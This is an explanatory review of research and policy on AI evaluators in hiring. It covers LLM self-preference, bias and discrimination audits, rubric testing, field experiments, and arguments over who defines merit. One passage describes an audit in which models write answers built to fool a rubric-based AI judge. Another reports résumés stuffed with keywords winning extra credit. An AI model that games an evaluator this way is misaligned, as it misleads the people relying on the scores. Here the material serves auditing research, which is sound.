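*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a setting where every applicant uses AI. Eleven models each wrote cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of those models scored the letters, with and without the candidate's CV. When evaluators saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale, and those written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When evaluators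 also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some evaluators still favored their own letters, by as much as 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

These effects are small compared with the 2.25 points that separated well-suited candidates from moderately suited ones on their CVs alone, so they matter mainly near a cut-off. In the worst pairing of writer models, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost out to weaker ones only because of which model wrote the letters. Applicants who can't pay for a better model are the most likely to lose out this way.

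The two studies explain self-preference differently. Xu and colleagues attribute it to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. They reduced the preference for machine text over human text by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé or by adding the votes of smaller models. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the advantage to measurable features of style, such as readability and how closely a letter follows the job advertisement, and found little advantage left after accounting for these. If Pagan and colleagues are right, an employer should decide whether echoing the advertisement deserves any credit, since it may once have shown effort but a language model now does it for everyone.

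### Fair scores from a screener that can't judge

Tests for unwanted influences usually look for gaps between groups, and those gaps vary between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares fourteen models using applications that differ only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than black ones. A 2024 model from the same company favoured black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 one showed no gap. A vendor's software update can therefore change who benefits even if the employer's rubric stays the same.

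But even a lottery would show no gap, so an audit should also check whether the evaluator can tell candidates apart. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested the free versions of eight AI platforms with three résumés, one each for a finance director, a human-resources manager and a senior fraud-prevention role. Webster submitted each résumé for its own job and for the other two, then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on whether the résumé matched the job. The share ranged from 79% for the fast version of ChatGPT to zero for Grok 3.

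For the human-resources job, Grok 3 gave the human-resources manager a score of 92. It gave the same score to the fraud candidate, a call-centre manager with a degree in graphic design, and 89 to the finance candidate. Grok 3 had looked almost perfectly neutral in the test of racial and gender bias. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality".

Some platforms also gave more credit to a service worker's résumé when it was stuffed with financial terms, for example in a line about overhearing conversations about working capital. The audit used only one genuine résumé per job, and its rankings are out of date because it tested models from mid-2025. Employers can still easily apply its main lesson by submitting a few obviously unsuitable résumés before trusting a bias audit.

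### One reading of "strong"

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model settles on one of several reasonable meanings of a word, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out the meaning. If a manager asks which candidate is most "qualified", the word could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with a team. The model may choose one of these and name a winner without mentioning the others. The manager then mistakes a value judgment for a finding, which the researchers call "normative smuggling".

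Defining the word only partly helps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. An employer could define a "strong" application as one that shows leadership, and the model would still have to decide whether running a school chess club is enough.

Ambiguity collapse differs from Pan and colleagues' "silent value completion", which concerns the relative weights of different criteria. Ambiguity collapse can happen within a single criterion, so a complete set of weights would not prevent it.

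The argument is conceptual, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. An employer with one vacancy, for example, needs an answer. They also describe a practical check: a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ. In hiring, this check would find applicants whose result depends on the policy's wording, but it would miss cases where every paraphrase leads the model to the same contestable reading.

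### Testing the rubric as an instrument

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric's wording alone could predict verdicts. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, decide whether AI models' medical answers met criteria written by doctors. They then trained a small program to predict those verdicts from the criterion, without the answer or the patient's question. It did better than chance, and so did a similar program for research questions outside medicine.

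More answers may fail some criteria simply because those criteria are harder to meet, so the researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they kept the criterion and produced two answers, one intended to meet it and one intended to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

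Bagaria and colleagues say that limited model capacity does not explain this, but they tested only one judge, a small model that was already old in 2026. Another small model wrote the contrasting answers and the reversed criteria, so some of the judge's apparent failures may be that model's mistakes. Current frontier models would probably do much better. The method is still useful because anyone can reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict changes.

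Roy, Pujari and colleagues at Amazon (2026) developed a broader audit. In *PReMISE*, they treat a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, so the same model with a different rubric counts as a different evaluator. In their example, a judge using a rubric that rewards "helpful, factual, and clear" answers gives a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return a product when the shop's policy allows 30.

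The audit covers four properties. It checks whether each criterion is well formed, for example whether it measures one thing a judge can observe. It measures reliability by whether different models agree, whether one model repeats its verdicts, and whether paraphrasing the rubric changes the scores. It measures preference fit by whether a judge using the rubric picks the answers people preferred. To test robustness, one model writes answers designed to score well while violating a criterion's purpose, and a second model, which doesn't see the scores, checks whether they violate it. The "Verified Fool Rate" is the share of attempts that succeed.

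The researchers compared rubrics from six methods and found that none was best on every property. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to robustness. Judges can agree because they share the same mistaken reading. Rubrics from Inverse CAI produced some of the highest agreement, yet 52% of attacks on them succeeded, compared with only 30% for Auto-Rubric, which produced the lowest agreement.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues then repaired their own rubrics. When they kept only the criteria on which people's preferred answers usually scored higher, the judges' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. When they rewrote criteria, for instance to state what a judge must not reward, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement. These gains are useful, but the audit assumes that people preferred the right answers. A hiring version would need a performance measure or a panel of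 recruiters in place of those people, so an employer would again have to choose what to predict.

### The comparison with human evaluators

Defenders of AI screening can reply, correctly, that people are inconsistent too. When Roy and colleagues asked experts to compare pairs of their résumés, 20.4% of the 186 judgments disagreed with the researchers' intended order. The three experienced recruiters who checked Webster's résumés ranked them in the same order but scored them differently. People also sometimes adjust a standard to suit a candidate they already like.

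An employer can also measure a model's weights far more precisely than a recruiter's, since no recruiter would rate 172,800 pairs. Researchers can measure the weights people use on a smaller scale, as Rotundo and Sackett did with managers. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend a version in which recruiters rate invented candidates and later receive recommendations of real ones based on those ratings, which gives them a reason to be honest. They have not yet compared recruiters with Gemini this way, so their results don't show whether recruiters would penalise newcomers more or less than Gemini did.

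This is the best argument for AI evaluators in this debate, but the weights apply only to the set-up tested. A different format, model or job can change them, so an employer has to test its own configuration and repeat the test after each update. The profiles at Malt were also unusually tidy. A regression can estimate weights only for the attributes that researchers varied, so it will miss the effect of anything else, such as a turn of phrase.

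Inconsistency between recruiters can help applicants. Someone rejected by a recruiter who dislikes career breaks can try another firm, but a model that penalises career breaks may be screening for both firms. In Pagan and colleagues' study, the nine AI evaluators' rankings of candidates correlated at 0.91 or more. Some of that agreement is reassuring, because half the candidates were chosen to fit the job better and the models ranked them higher. But if the models also share a questionable preference, applying to a firm that uses a different one of them won't help.

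An employer that dislikes how a model weighs qualifications could have the model only mark which ones a résumé shows, then combine them with an ordinary formula. The employer would then have to choose the weights openly, but the model would still have to read the résumé correctly. In Roy and colleagues' checklist test, all four models reliably detected added qualifications, but the rate at which they detected missing required ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

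## Field studies of hiring systems in use

Tests with invented applicants can show what an evaluator rewards, but not whether the people it favours do the job well. Researchers can learn that only by following real applicants through a real hiring process. Few have managed this, and they have usually had to work with whatever outcomes the employer recorded.

### What vendors have disclosed

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reports an April 2019 search of the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments, such as questionnaires, video interviews and games. The researchers wanted to know what each assessment predicted, what data the vendor had used to build it, and whether anyone had checked that it worked.

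Eight vendors built assessments from data on the client's own past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of service. Other vendors had experts pick the traits a job seemed to need, then combined the scores into a single measure of "fit". One company, 8 and Above, profiled more than 60 traits from a video and also reported one overall score.

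Thirteen of the 18 vendor websites had no information on validation, and on two more the vendor only claimed to have done some. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its psychometric tests, but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit".

Vendors said more about bias. Fifteen mentioned it, and all those that made concrete claims focused on similar pass rates for different groups, in line with the 80% rule. Raghavan and colleagues point to a legal reason for this focus. The Uniform Guidelines require validation only where a test has an adverse impact, so a vendor that evens out the pass rates also removes the employer's legal need to check whether the test predicts anything.

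Vendors may have done more than their websites describe, and the market has changed since 2019. Vendors now publish the criteria for several products, but this does not show that the criteria predict good work.

Avery and colleagues describe one current tool in more detail, an interview platform that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time of their experiment. The platform transcribes recorded answers, and a model rates them from 0 to 5 on qualities such as drive, adaptability and composure. Its developers trained the model on over 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so it predicts how experts would rate an answer, not sales or retention. The model rates each of five answers on communication and one other quality. If the final score is a simple average of those ten ratings, communication accounts for half of it, which may be more than an employer wants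 when hiring programmers.

### Two objectives, one set of records

A screening algorithm's objective can matter as much as its data. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers built two screening algorithms and worked out which applicants each would have selected for interview, but neither was used in real hiring decisions.

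Both algorithms started with the records of 2,617 people whom the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and used them to estimate each new applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The first used ordinary supervised learning, meaning it learned from past cases with known results, and picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants whose records differed more from those the algorithm had learned from. Computer scientists call this an upper confidence bound, because it ranks people by the top of the range in which their true chance plausibly lies.

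Suppose an economics graduate has an estimated chance of 20%. The firm has interviewed many economists, so the true figure is unlikely to be more than 4 points higher. A theatre graduate has an estimated chance of 15%, but the firm has interviewed so few that the true figure could be 12 points higher. The first algorithm compares only the estimates and picks the economist. The second adds the 4 and 12 points as bonuses and picks the theatre graduate, by 27 to 24. If theatre graduates then do badly in interviews, their estimate and bonus both fall, and the second algorithm stops choosing them. If they do well, the firm has found good staff whom the first algorithm might never have picked.

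The researchers ran both algorithms on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating them after every 100 applicants. About 13% of the applicants were black or Hispanic.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Supervised learning plus uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

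The algorithms began with the same data and the same estimates, and their data diverged later only because they chose different people, so the bonus must have caused the difference between them. Both did far better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but the algorithm without the bonus more than halved the share of black and Hispanic interviewees, while the one with the bonus more than doubled it. The bonus probably reduced the number of successful interviews, since the hire rate was 27% with it and 32% without it. Li and colleagues point out that the gain in diversity would last only if the newly favoured applicants were as good as the others.

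Part of the bonus came from race, because the algorithm treated an uncommon race like any other uncommon feature. An American employer that used this version would be treating applicants differently by race. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so once the data no longer included this shared trait, the algorithm treated their education and work histories as more unusual. An employer that wants to explore must therefore also decide which differences between applicants should count toward the bonus.

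In this study, a good applicant is someone the firm hires. The firm's hiring team graded candidates on technical skill, communication and cultural fit, then voted. Both algorithms were built on that team's conception of merit and differed only in how they searched for people who would satisfy it. Job performance would be a more independent check, but only 296 of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among them, applicants the algorithms scored highly tended to have better ratings, while those the recruiters preferred tended to have worse ones, but the group is too small and too selected for this to be conclusive.

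### Outcomes that nobody observed

The hire rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because the firm never interviewed most of the people the algorithms would have picked. This is a more severe form of the range restriction that affects validation studies. The firm has no outcome for anyone it rejected, so it can't tell whether a rejection was a mistake.

Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They first looked only at people the firm had interviewed. Where supervised learning and a model of the recruiters' preferences favoured different applicants, the firm hired 17–20% of those the algorithm favoured and 5–8% of those the recruiter model favoured. But recruiters may be most useful for rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview, which this comparison would miss.

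To produce the estimates in the table, the researchers therefore also used interviewed applicants as stand-ins for people with similar records whom the firm had not interviewed. This method works only if the recruiters did not notice anything important that is missing from the data.

The third method tested that assumption. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others. If screeners could spot hidden talent, applicants who got past a strict screener should have been more likely to be hired than those who got past a lenient one, but they were not. This result makes the estimates more credible, especially for borderline applicants, but it is weaker evidence about applicants whom every screener would have rejected.

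An employer could avoid most of these assumptions by interviewing a small random share of applicants, whatever their scores. The US Army Air Forces did something similar when they let pilot candidates into training regardless of score. The interviews would cost money, but the firm would find out which good applicants its evaluator was missing.

Avery and colleagues used another method to track applicants whom an employer might have rejected. They recruited real applicants for three kinds of technology job in the United States, and had both the AI tool and professional recruiters score 1,019 recorded interviews. About a year later, they searched for the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. About 44% of those who had completed an interview had a new job or role. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of having a new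 job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers included both scores in one calculation, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9 points, though the difference was only marginally significant.

The AI tool was therefore probably the better predictor, but not a good one, since its scores explained only 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job also shows only that another employer wanted the person, which doesn't mean they did the work well. Because many large companies use this platform, some of those employers may have relied on the same tool. If so, its scores would look accurate partly because employers had acted on them.

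The recruiters and the AI also favoured different people, with men making up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the AI's. Which shortlist is better depends on whether finding a job within a year is a fair test of merit.

Neither shortlist could include people who had dropped out. Only 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of the 94 people invited to a live video interview and 85% of a group who only had to confirm their interest. Applicants with degrees dropped out at similar rates, and women were about 5 points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. The recorded format seems to have put off far more people than the AI did, since telling people that AI would judge them instead of a person lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be chance.

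### AI-led interviews in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel ran their randomised experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Of 67,056 eligible applications, 40,103 went to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and the remaining applicants could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. The recruiters then used the interviews and the applicants' scores on language and analytical tests to decide who received offers.

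| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

AI interviews led to relative gains of 12% in offers, 18% in starts and 17% in retention, although most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. Retention rose because more people started work. Those who started were no more likely to stay, with 82% in each group still there after a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% retention advantage among people who had started, but in the study that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

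One reason for the extra offers may be that the AI covered more topics, with a median of nine per interview against five for human interviewers. Recruiters were told to judge everyone by the same criteria, but they relied less on interview scores and more on the language test for applicants the AI had interviewed. Using an AI interviewer therefore changed the implicit weights without anyone changing the specification.

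The firm supplied the conception of merit in this experiment. Recruiters rated interviews on customer-service experience, spoken English, the risk that the applicant would soon leave, and whether the applicant's salary expectations fitted the wage on offer. The firm judged its hiring by whether people started the job and stayed a month. By that measure, even someone who had treated customers well was a failed hire if they left after three weeks for a better-paid job.

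Such a measure makes sense because call centres lose staff quickly, and training someone who leaves at once is a waste. On Daniels's productivity view, the risk of leaving can count. Mulligan would have more trouble with salary expectations, because they have no bearing on how well anyone does the work. An applicant with few other options may expect less pay and be less likely to quit, so these two criteria could reward desperation. The experiment did not test for this.

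The September 2026 version of the study adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than other hires. This makes the result more convincing, because the firm could have gained more starters who did worse work. However, Zhao and Wei note that the retention gain covers only a short period. Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist after the study, although the firm had no role in the analysis.

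A follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi concerns the applicants who could choose their interviewer. Of these, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. A firm could therefore infer something about applicants' ability from their choice. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, the researchers used the experiment's data to model how firms might treat this information. If a firm ignored the choice, it would hire more people, including more poor matches. If it used the choice without telling applicants, it would hire more accurately, but weaker applicants would do worse than under random assignment. They would still do worse if everyone knew the firm was using it. Using the choice secretly would fail Wisniewska's transparency condition, since applicants could not expect that picking an interviewer was part of the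 test.

### Managers who overruled the test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines how managers used their power to overrule a job test at 15 firms that had introduced one for low-skilled service work. After testing began, new hires stayed about 15% longer. But when managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more frequently made hires who left sooner. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they had information the test missed.

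This casts doubt on the idea that human review will correct an evaluator's mistakes. The test predates today's language models, but a recruiter who overrules an AI score can be wrong in the same way. The finding is an average, so some managers may have had good judgment. An employer could check its own managers' judgment by recording each exception with its reason and comparing the results later.

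However, the comparison is based on how long people stayed. These firms had good reason to care about that, since turnover was costly and workers spent much of their short time there in paid training. But if a manager picks a lower-scoring applicant who is unusually kind to customers and leaves after eight months for a nursing course, that choice counts as a mistake by this measure. The study is therefore strong evidence against letting managers freely overrule a test when the aim is to keep staff, but weaker evidence when the aim is something else.

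### Cost in place of illness

The clearest measurement of the effect of choosing a wrong target comes from medical care, not hiring. American health systems used the algorithm that Kasy cites, which treated cost as a stand-in for health, to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. As Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues explained in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

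The researchers could show that cost was the wrong target because they had a second measure, medical signs of uncontrolled illness, that did not depend on spending. Employers rarely have such an independent measure. A firm that trains an evaluator on past promotions could make the same mistake if its managers promote women more slowly than equally good men, but the only other record it can check against may be ratings from the same managers.

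The programme was also clearly meant to address illness, so once the two measures disagreed, nobody had much reason to defend using cost. Hiring disputes are often harder to settle. The call-centre recruiter could track for a year how long its hires stayed and how many customers' problems they solved. If one interviewer's hires stayed longer and the other's solved more problems, the firm would have accurate data on both but would still have to decide which mattered more.

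## Arguments over who has the right to decide

The company that pays the call-centre staff has the most obvious claim to decide whether long service matters more than solved problems. But workers, applicants, professions, governments and software vendors can also argue for a say. Someone with a good claim to decide one part of a specification may not have a good claim to decide the rest. A person who knows how to test for patience, for instance, has no special authority on how much patience should count.

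### The employer

An employer has a claim to decide what counts as merit because it owns the business, knows what it wants from a job, pays for a bad hire and answers in court if its standard is unlawful. Liability is probably the best of these reasons, since it would be unfair to hold a firm responsible for criteria somebody else imposed on it.

Employers often know less than they seem to about which hiring criteria work. Bhargava and Assadi (2024), in *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice*, cite a finding that only about a third of US companies monitor whether their hiring practices lead to good employees. A firm that never checks does not know whether its criteria select the employees it wants. Owning a warehouse entitles a firm to decide what goes on the shelves, but it is less clear that ownership entitles it to set whatever standard it likes for other people's livelihoods. In *Private Government*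 (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares employers' power over their staff to that of a government which the governed have no part in choosing.

Employers can reply that applicants who dislike a standard are free to apply elsewhere. This argument works well for a bakery with its own standard for bakers, provided that other bakeries use different standards.

### Choosing whom to work with

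Bhargava and Assadi defend the employer's choice without relying on its accuracy. If interviews exist only to predict performance and fit, they are hard to justify, because they are expensive and often predict badly. In one study that Bhargava and Assadi review, a medical school's committee chose students largely on preferences it formed in interviews, but those it initially accepted and those it initially rejected did about equally well in their training. If an algorithm predicts better, an employer who wants only predictions should drop the interview.

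Bhargava and Assadi answer that people also value being able to choose whom they relate to at work. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued that a choice can matter because it expresses the chooser's own judgment. To adapt one of his examples, software might pick an anniversary present that your partner would like better than anything you would have found, but you would still lose something by not choosing it yourself. They therefore hold that algorithms, however accurate, should not entirely replace interviews.

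The argument is a good one for people who will work together, so it supports a team's claim to decide better than a company's. Nurses at a small clinic who interview a future colleague exercise the choice that Bhargava and Assadi value. A recruiter who fills posts at a distant call centre does not, so little of that value is lost if software chooses instead.

Choosing congenial colleagues also disadvantages people whom nobody finds congenial. Bhargava and Assadi themselves cite Lauren Rivera's 2012 study of elite professional firms, which found that employers often looked for people who shared their leisure pursuits and style of self-presentation. An employer could limit this harm by letting the team choose only among applicants who meet criteria the employer set beforehand.

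### The profession

Members of a profession can recognise good work where employers and the public can't. A hospital manager may be unable to tell a careful surgeon from a lucky one, but other surgeons can. Professional standards also protect outsiders against employers. If a firm wanted its evaluator to reward accountants for hiding losses, other accountants would count hiding losses as a fault, even if it raised the firm's share price.

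However, people already in an occupation benefit when it is hard for others to enter. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that doctors used licensing to restrict their numbers and keep their incomes up. Expertise in doing a job is also different from authority over what the job is for, and some police departments hired for brawn even though they had experts on policing.

One way to use a profession's expertise while limiting the influence of its self-interest is to let it set a minimum standard, such as a licence, and leave the ranking of qualified people to others. Someone outside the profession still has to monitor that standard, since raising it is the easiest way to keep newcomers out.

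### Workers and applicants

Selection affects applicants most, but existing staff have to work beside whoever gets the job. Staff also know things that a job description omits, such as which customers shout and who calms them down. Where a German workplace has a works council, which the employees elect, the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's consent for guidelines on selecting new staff. A 2021 amendment confirmed that this includes guidelines that AI helps to draw up.

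But their interests conflict. Existing workers may prefer criteria that protect their position or favour their friends. Applicants also disagree with each other. Candidates A and B in the earlier example would each want the weights that rank them first. Applicants have no organisation to speak for them either, and most of the people next year's evaluator will judge haven't applied yet.

Workers and applicants have an interest in the outcome, but so does the employer, so that interest can't disqualify them. It is a reason to consult them early, before anyone knows whom a weighting favours, and to find separate representatives for applicants, because a works council represents people who already have jobs.

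### Young's democratic proposal

Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* that selectors can't measure merit neutrally, so choosing the criteria is a political decision that institutions should make democratically. Her case depends on the best positions being scarce and bringing income, independence and authority over other people. The criteria for choosing a hospital manager, for example, help determine who gives orders to nurses and how patients fare, so they are more like a law than a private preference.

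The argument for a vote requires that a choice give someone power over others, as well as involve values. People also choose their spouses by their values, but that doesn't entitle the neighbours to a say. The argument is therefore much stronger for hospital managers than for a family firm's window cleaner.

A group could agree on criteria once for a whole type of job. This would address the objection that group decisions would be hopelessly slow because no employer could hold a meeting about each of 400 applications. AI evaluators make this approach more practical because one specification may govern thousands of decisions, so a few days of argument would add very little time per applicant. Changing the criteria would take longer, though, which matters if recruiters revise them as often as they say.

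A more serious worry is whether the public is competent to decide. A public meeting can't work out which questions reveal a good anaesthetist, but patients can say how much it matters that a doctor explains the risks, and specialists can then find a way to test for it. But a technical choice, such as using a six-point scale instead of a ten-point one, may change who does well, so the specialists would have to report such effects to the people who set the aims.

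A third objection comes from freedom of association. A string quartet whose audience chose the new cellist would be a different sort of quartet, and a church could hardly let unbelievers define a good priest. American law partly recognises such claims. Title VII applies only to employers with at least 15 staff, and it lets religious organisations prefer members of their own faith. A corporation with 50,000 employees has a much weaker claim than a quartet, because nearly all of its employees will never meet one another.

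Voters can also be unjust. In the widget factory, the workforce would happily vote for a criterion that excluded Daryl. Young therefore limits what voters may decide. The criteria and the values behind them must be public, they may not exclude any social group, and an institution may prefer members of a group only to counter oppression or disadvantage. These limits would protect Daryl, but their authority can't come from the vote they restrict. Young needs principles of justice that hold whatever a workforce decides, and an employer acting alone could respect the same principles. Democracy adds a way to choose among the criteria those principles permit.

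### A government defines merit

An elected government can claim to act for everyone, including future applicants whom no union represents. It can set limits for all employers, as Congress did in Title VII, and it also chooses the criteria for hiring its own staff. The US government set such criteria in its Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025, which carried out an executive order President Trump had signed in January. The order called for recruits "dedicated to the furtherance of American ideals, values, and interests".

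The plan required four essay questions in every federal job posting at grade GS-5 or above, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. GS-5 is a junior grade that pays less than $50,000 a year in Washington. Three of the questions covered the applicant's commitment to the Constitution, efficiency, and work ethic. The other, listed third, asked how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and priorities, and which one or two were "significant to you". Lawfare noted that agency leaders or their delegates were also to hold a final interview to confirm "organizational fit and commitment to American ideals".

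The government sees this as democratic control of the bureaucracy. It argues that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, so an official who won't help with it is bad at the job, however skilled. An OPM official said that the president has "the power of superintendence over the Executive Branch" and was not imposing a loyalty test (Axios' *Trump administration sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy*). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that the essays were optional and that hiring decisions could not consider political beliefs (Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*). A June 2025 memo had already warned managers against treating the answers as an "ideological litmus test" (Government Executive's *OPM deemphasizes ‘favorite EO’ essay following legal challenge*, 2025).

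The two parts of this defence are hard to reconcile. If willingness to advance the president's policies is part of merit, managers should count applicants' answers. There is little reason to ask the question if they may not. OPM could say that an answer shows how well applicants would carry out a policy, whatever they think of it, but asking which orders are significant to them invites a statement of belief.

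Three federal unions sued in November 2025. In their complaint, which Democracy Forward (2025) published, they accept that some of the questions relate to job performance but argue that the third has nothing to do with merit. On this view, career officials serve one president after another, so support for the current one can't be a qualification. Congress had put much the same idea into law in the Civil Service Reform Act, which bars employment decisions about these jobs based on political affiliation. The dispute was therefore between a president's plan and a statute, both made by elected officials.

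The Federation of American Scientists and the Niskanen Center, two policy organisations, found both "lots to like" and "dangerous partisanship" in OPM's hiring memos (Federation of American Scientists' *Breaking Down the New Memos on Federal Hiring*).

On 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole blocked the third question, which had by then appeared in more than 70,000 job postings. *US judge blocks Trump administration’s ‘loyalty’ question for job applicants* (Raymond, 2026) reports that he noted agencies had asked it of people applying to be crane operators and couriers of nuclear materials. He held that the unions would probably succeed in showing "no legitimate governmental interest in inquiring into the political beliefs of applicants". *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026) reports that he also found he could not stop agencies from considering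 answers they already had.

The order is preliminary and holds while the case proceeds, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions. Two weeks later, OPM had replaced the question with one that is less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions (Wagner, 2026, *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*).

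The unions have the better argument about most of these jobs. OPM requires documentation that a scored competency is critical to the job, and nobody could show that a crane operator needs a favourite executive order. The government's case is stronger for senior policy advisers, but presidents can already fill many such posts with political appointees. The new question keeps the most defensible part of the government's idea, since carrying out lawful instructions is part of nearly every job.

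Robles (2026) reported in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* that OPM is encouraging agencies to use AI in hiring. If managers read the applications, thousands of them could each decide how seriously to take an essay about executive orders. If a single model scored the essays, it would give an administration's idea of merit the same weight in every job posting.

### The vendor and the model developer

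When a recruiter accepts a vendor's drafted set-up unchanged, the vendor's idea of merit applies, even though nobody elected the vendor and few employers mean to give it that authority. The case for allowing this rests on competence. A vendor sees results from many clients and can afford a validation study that a firm with thirty staff can't. A default that specialists have tested may be better than what a busy manager would write.

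The vendor, however, answers to the employers who pay it, not the people it scores. It may decline responsibility, as Workday did when it told the court that it made none of the decisions at issue. A company can't reasonably claim the authority to set a standard while denying responsibility for it. The developer of the underlying language model is even further removed from the hiring decision, since its staff influenced how the model interprets "strong communicator" without knowing that anyone would use the model to hire salespeople.

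Vendors can truthfully say that customers are free to change any default setting on the screen, but no menu lists a model's implicit weights, such as Gemini's heavy penalty for inexperience at Malt. A vendor has a good claim to propose criteria and test them, but if it wants employers to take responsibility for the result, it has to show them what its evaluator rewards.

### One odd standard or the same one everywhere

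In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary rule need not wrong the people it excludes from a single firm, but does wrong them when it shuts them out of much of the job market.

A more accurate evaluator may still increase the number of qualified people whom every employer rejects. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers. If each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them, independently of the others, there are 1,500 wrongful rejections, but only about two people are rejected by all five. Now suppose all five employers adopt one shared model that wrongly rejects only 10%, and always the same 10%. Each employer then makes a third as many mistakes as before, and wrongful rejections fall to 500, but 100 people are rejected by all five.

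Employers can lose as well. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021) that two firms may hire worse people overall if both adopt the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than either firm's own judgment. Suppose there is one outstanding applicant and the firms pick in random order. Each firm's recruiter spots her 60% of the time, independently of the other, so she has an 84% chance of being hired. A shared tool spots her 80% of the time, but if it misses her, both firms do, so her chance falls to 80%.

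| Who screens | Firm 1's chance of hiring her | Firm 2's chance | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Firm 1 uses the tool | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the tool | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the tool, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than when they relied on recruiters. The best result for everyone comes when the two firms use different methods.

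*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) places this problem within a wider theory of opportunity by the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. Fishkin uses the term "bottleneck" for any decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access, from a weak preference to an absolute bar. Its legitimacy depends on how well its purpose justifies it. The paper uses Bernard Williams's example of a society in which warriors get everything worth having and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if every child had the same training and the contest measured fighting ability perfectly, a child with a gift for writing or carpentry could still complain that there was only one way to succeed.

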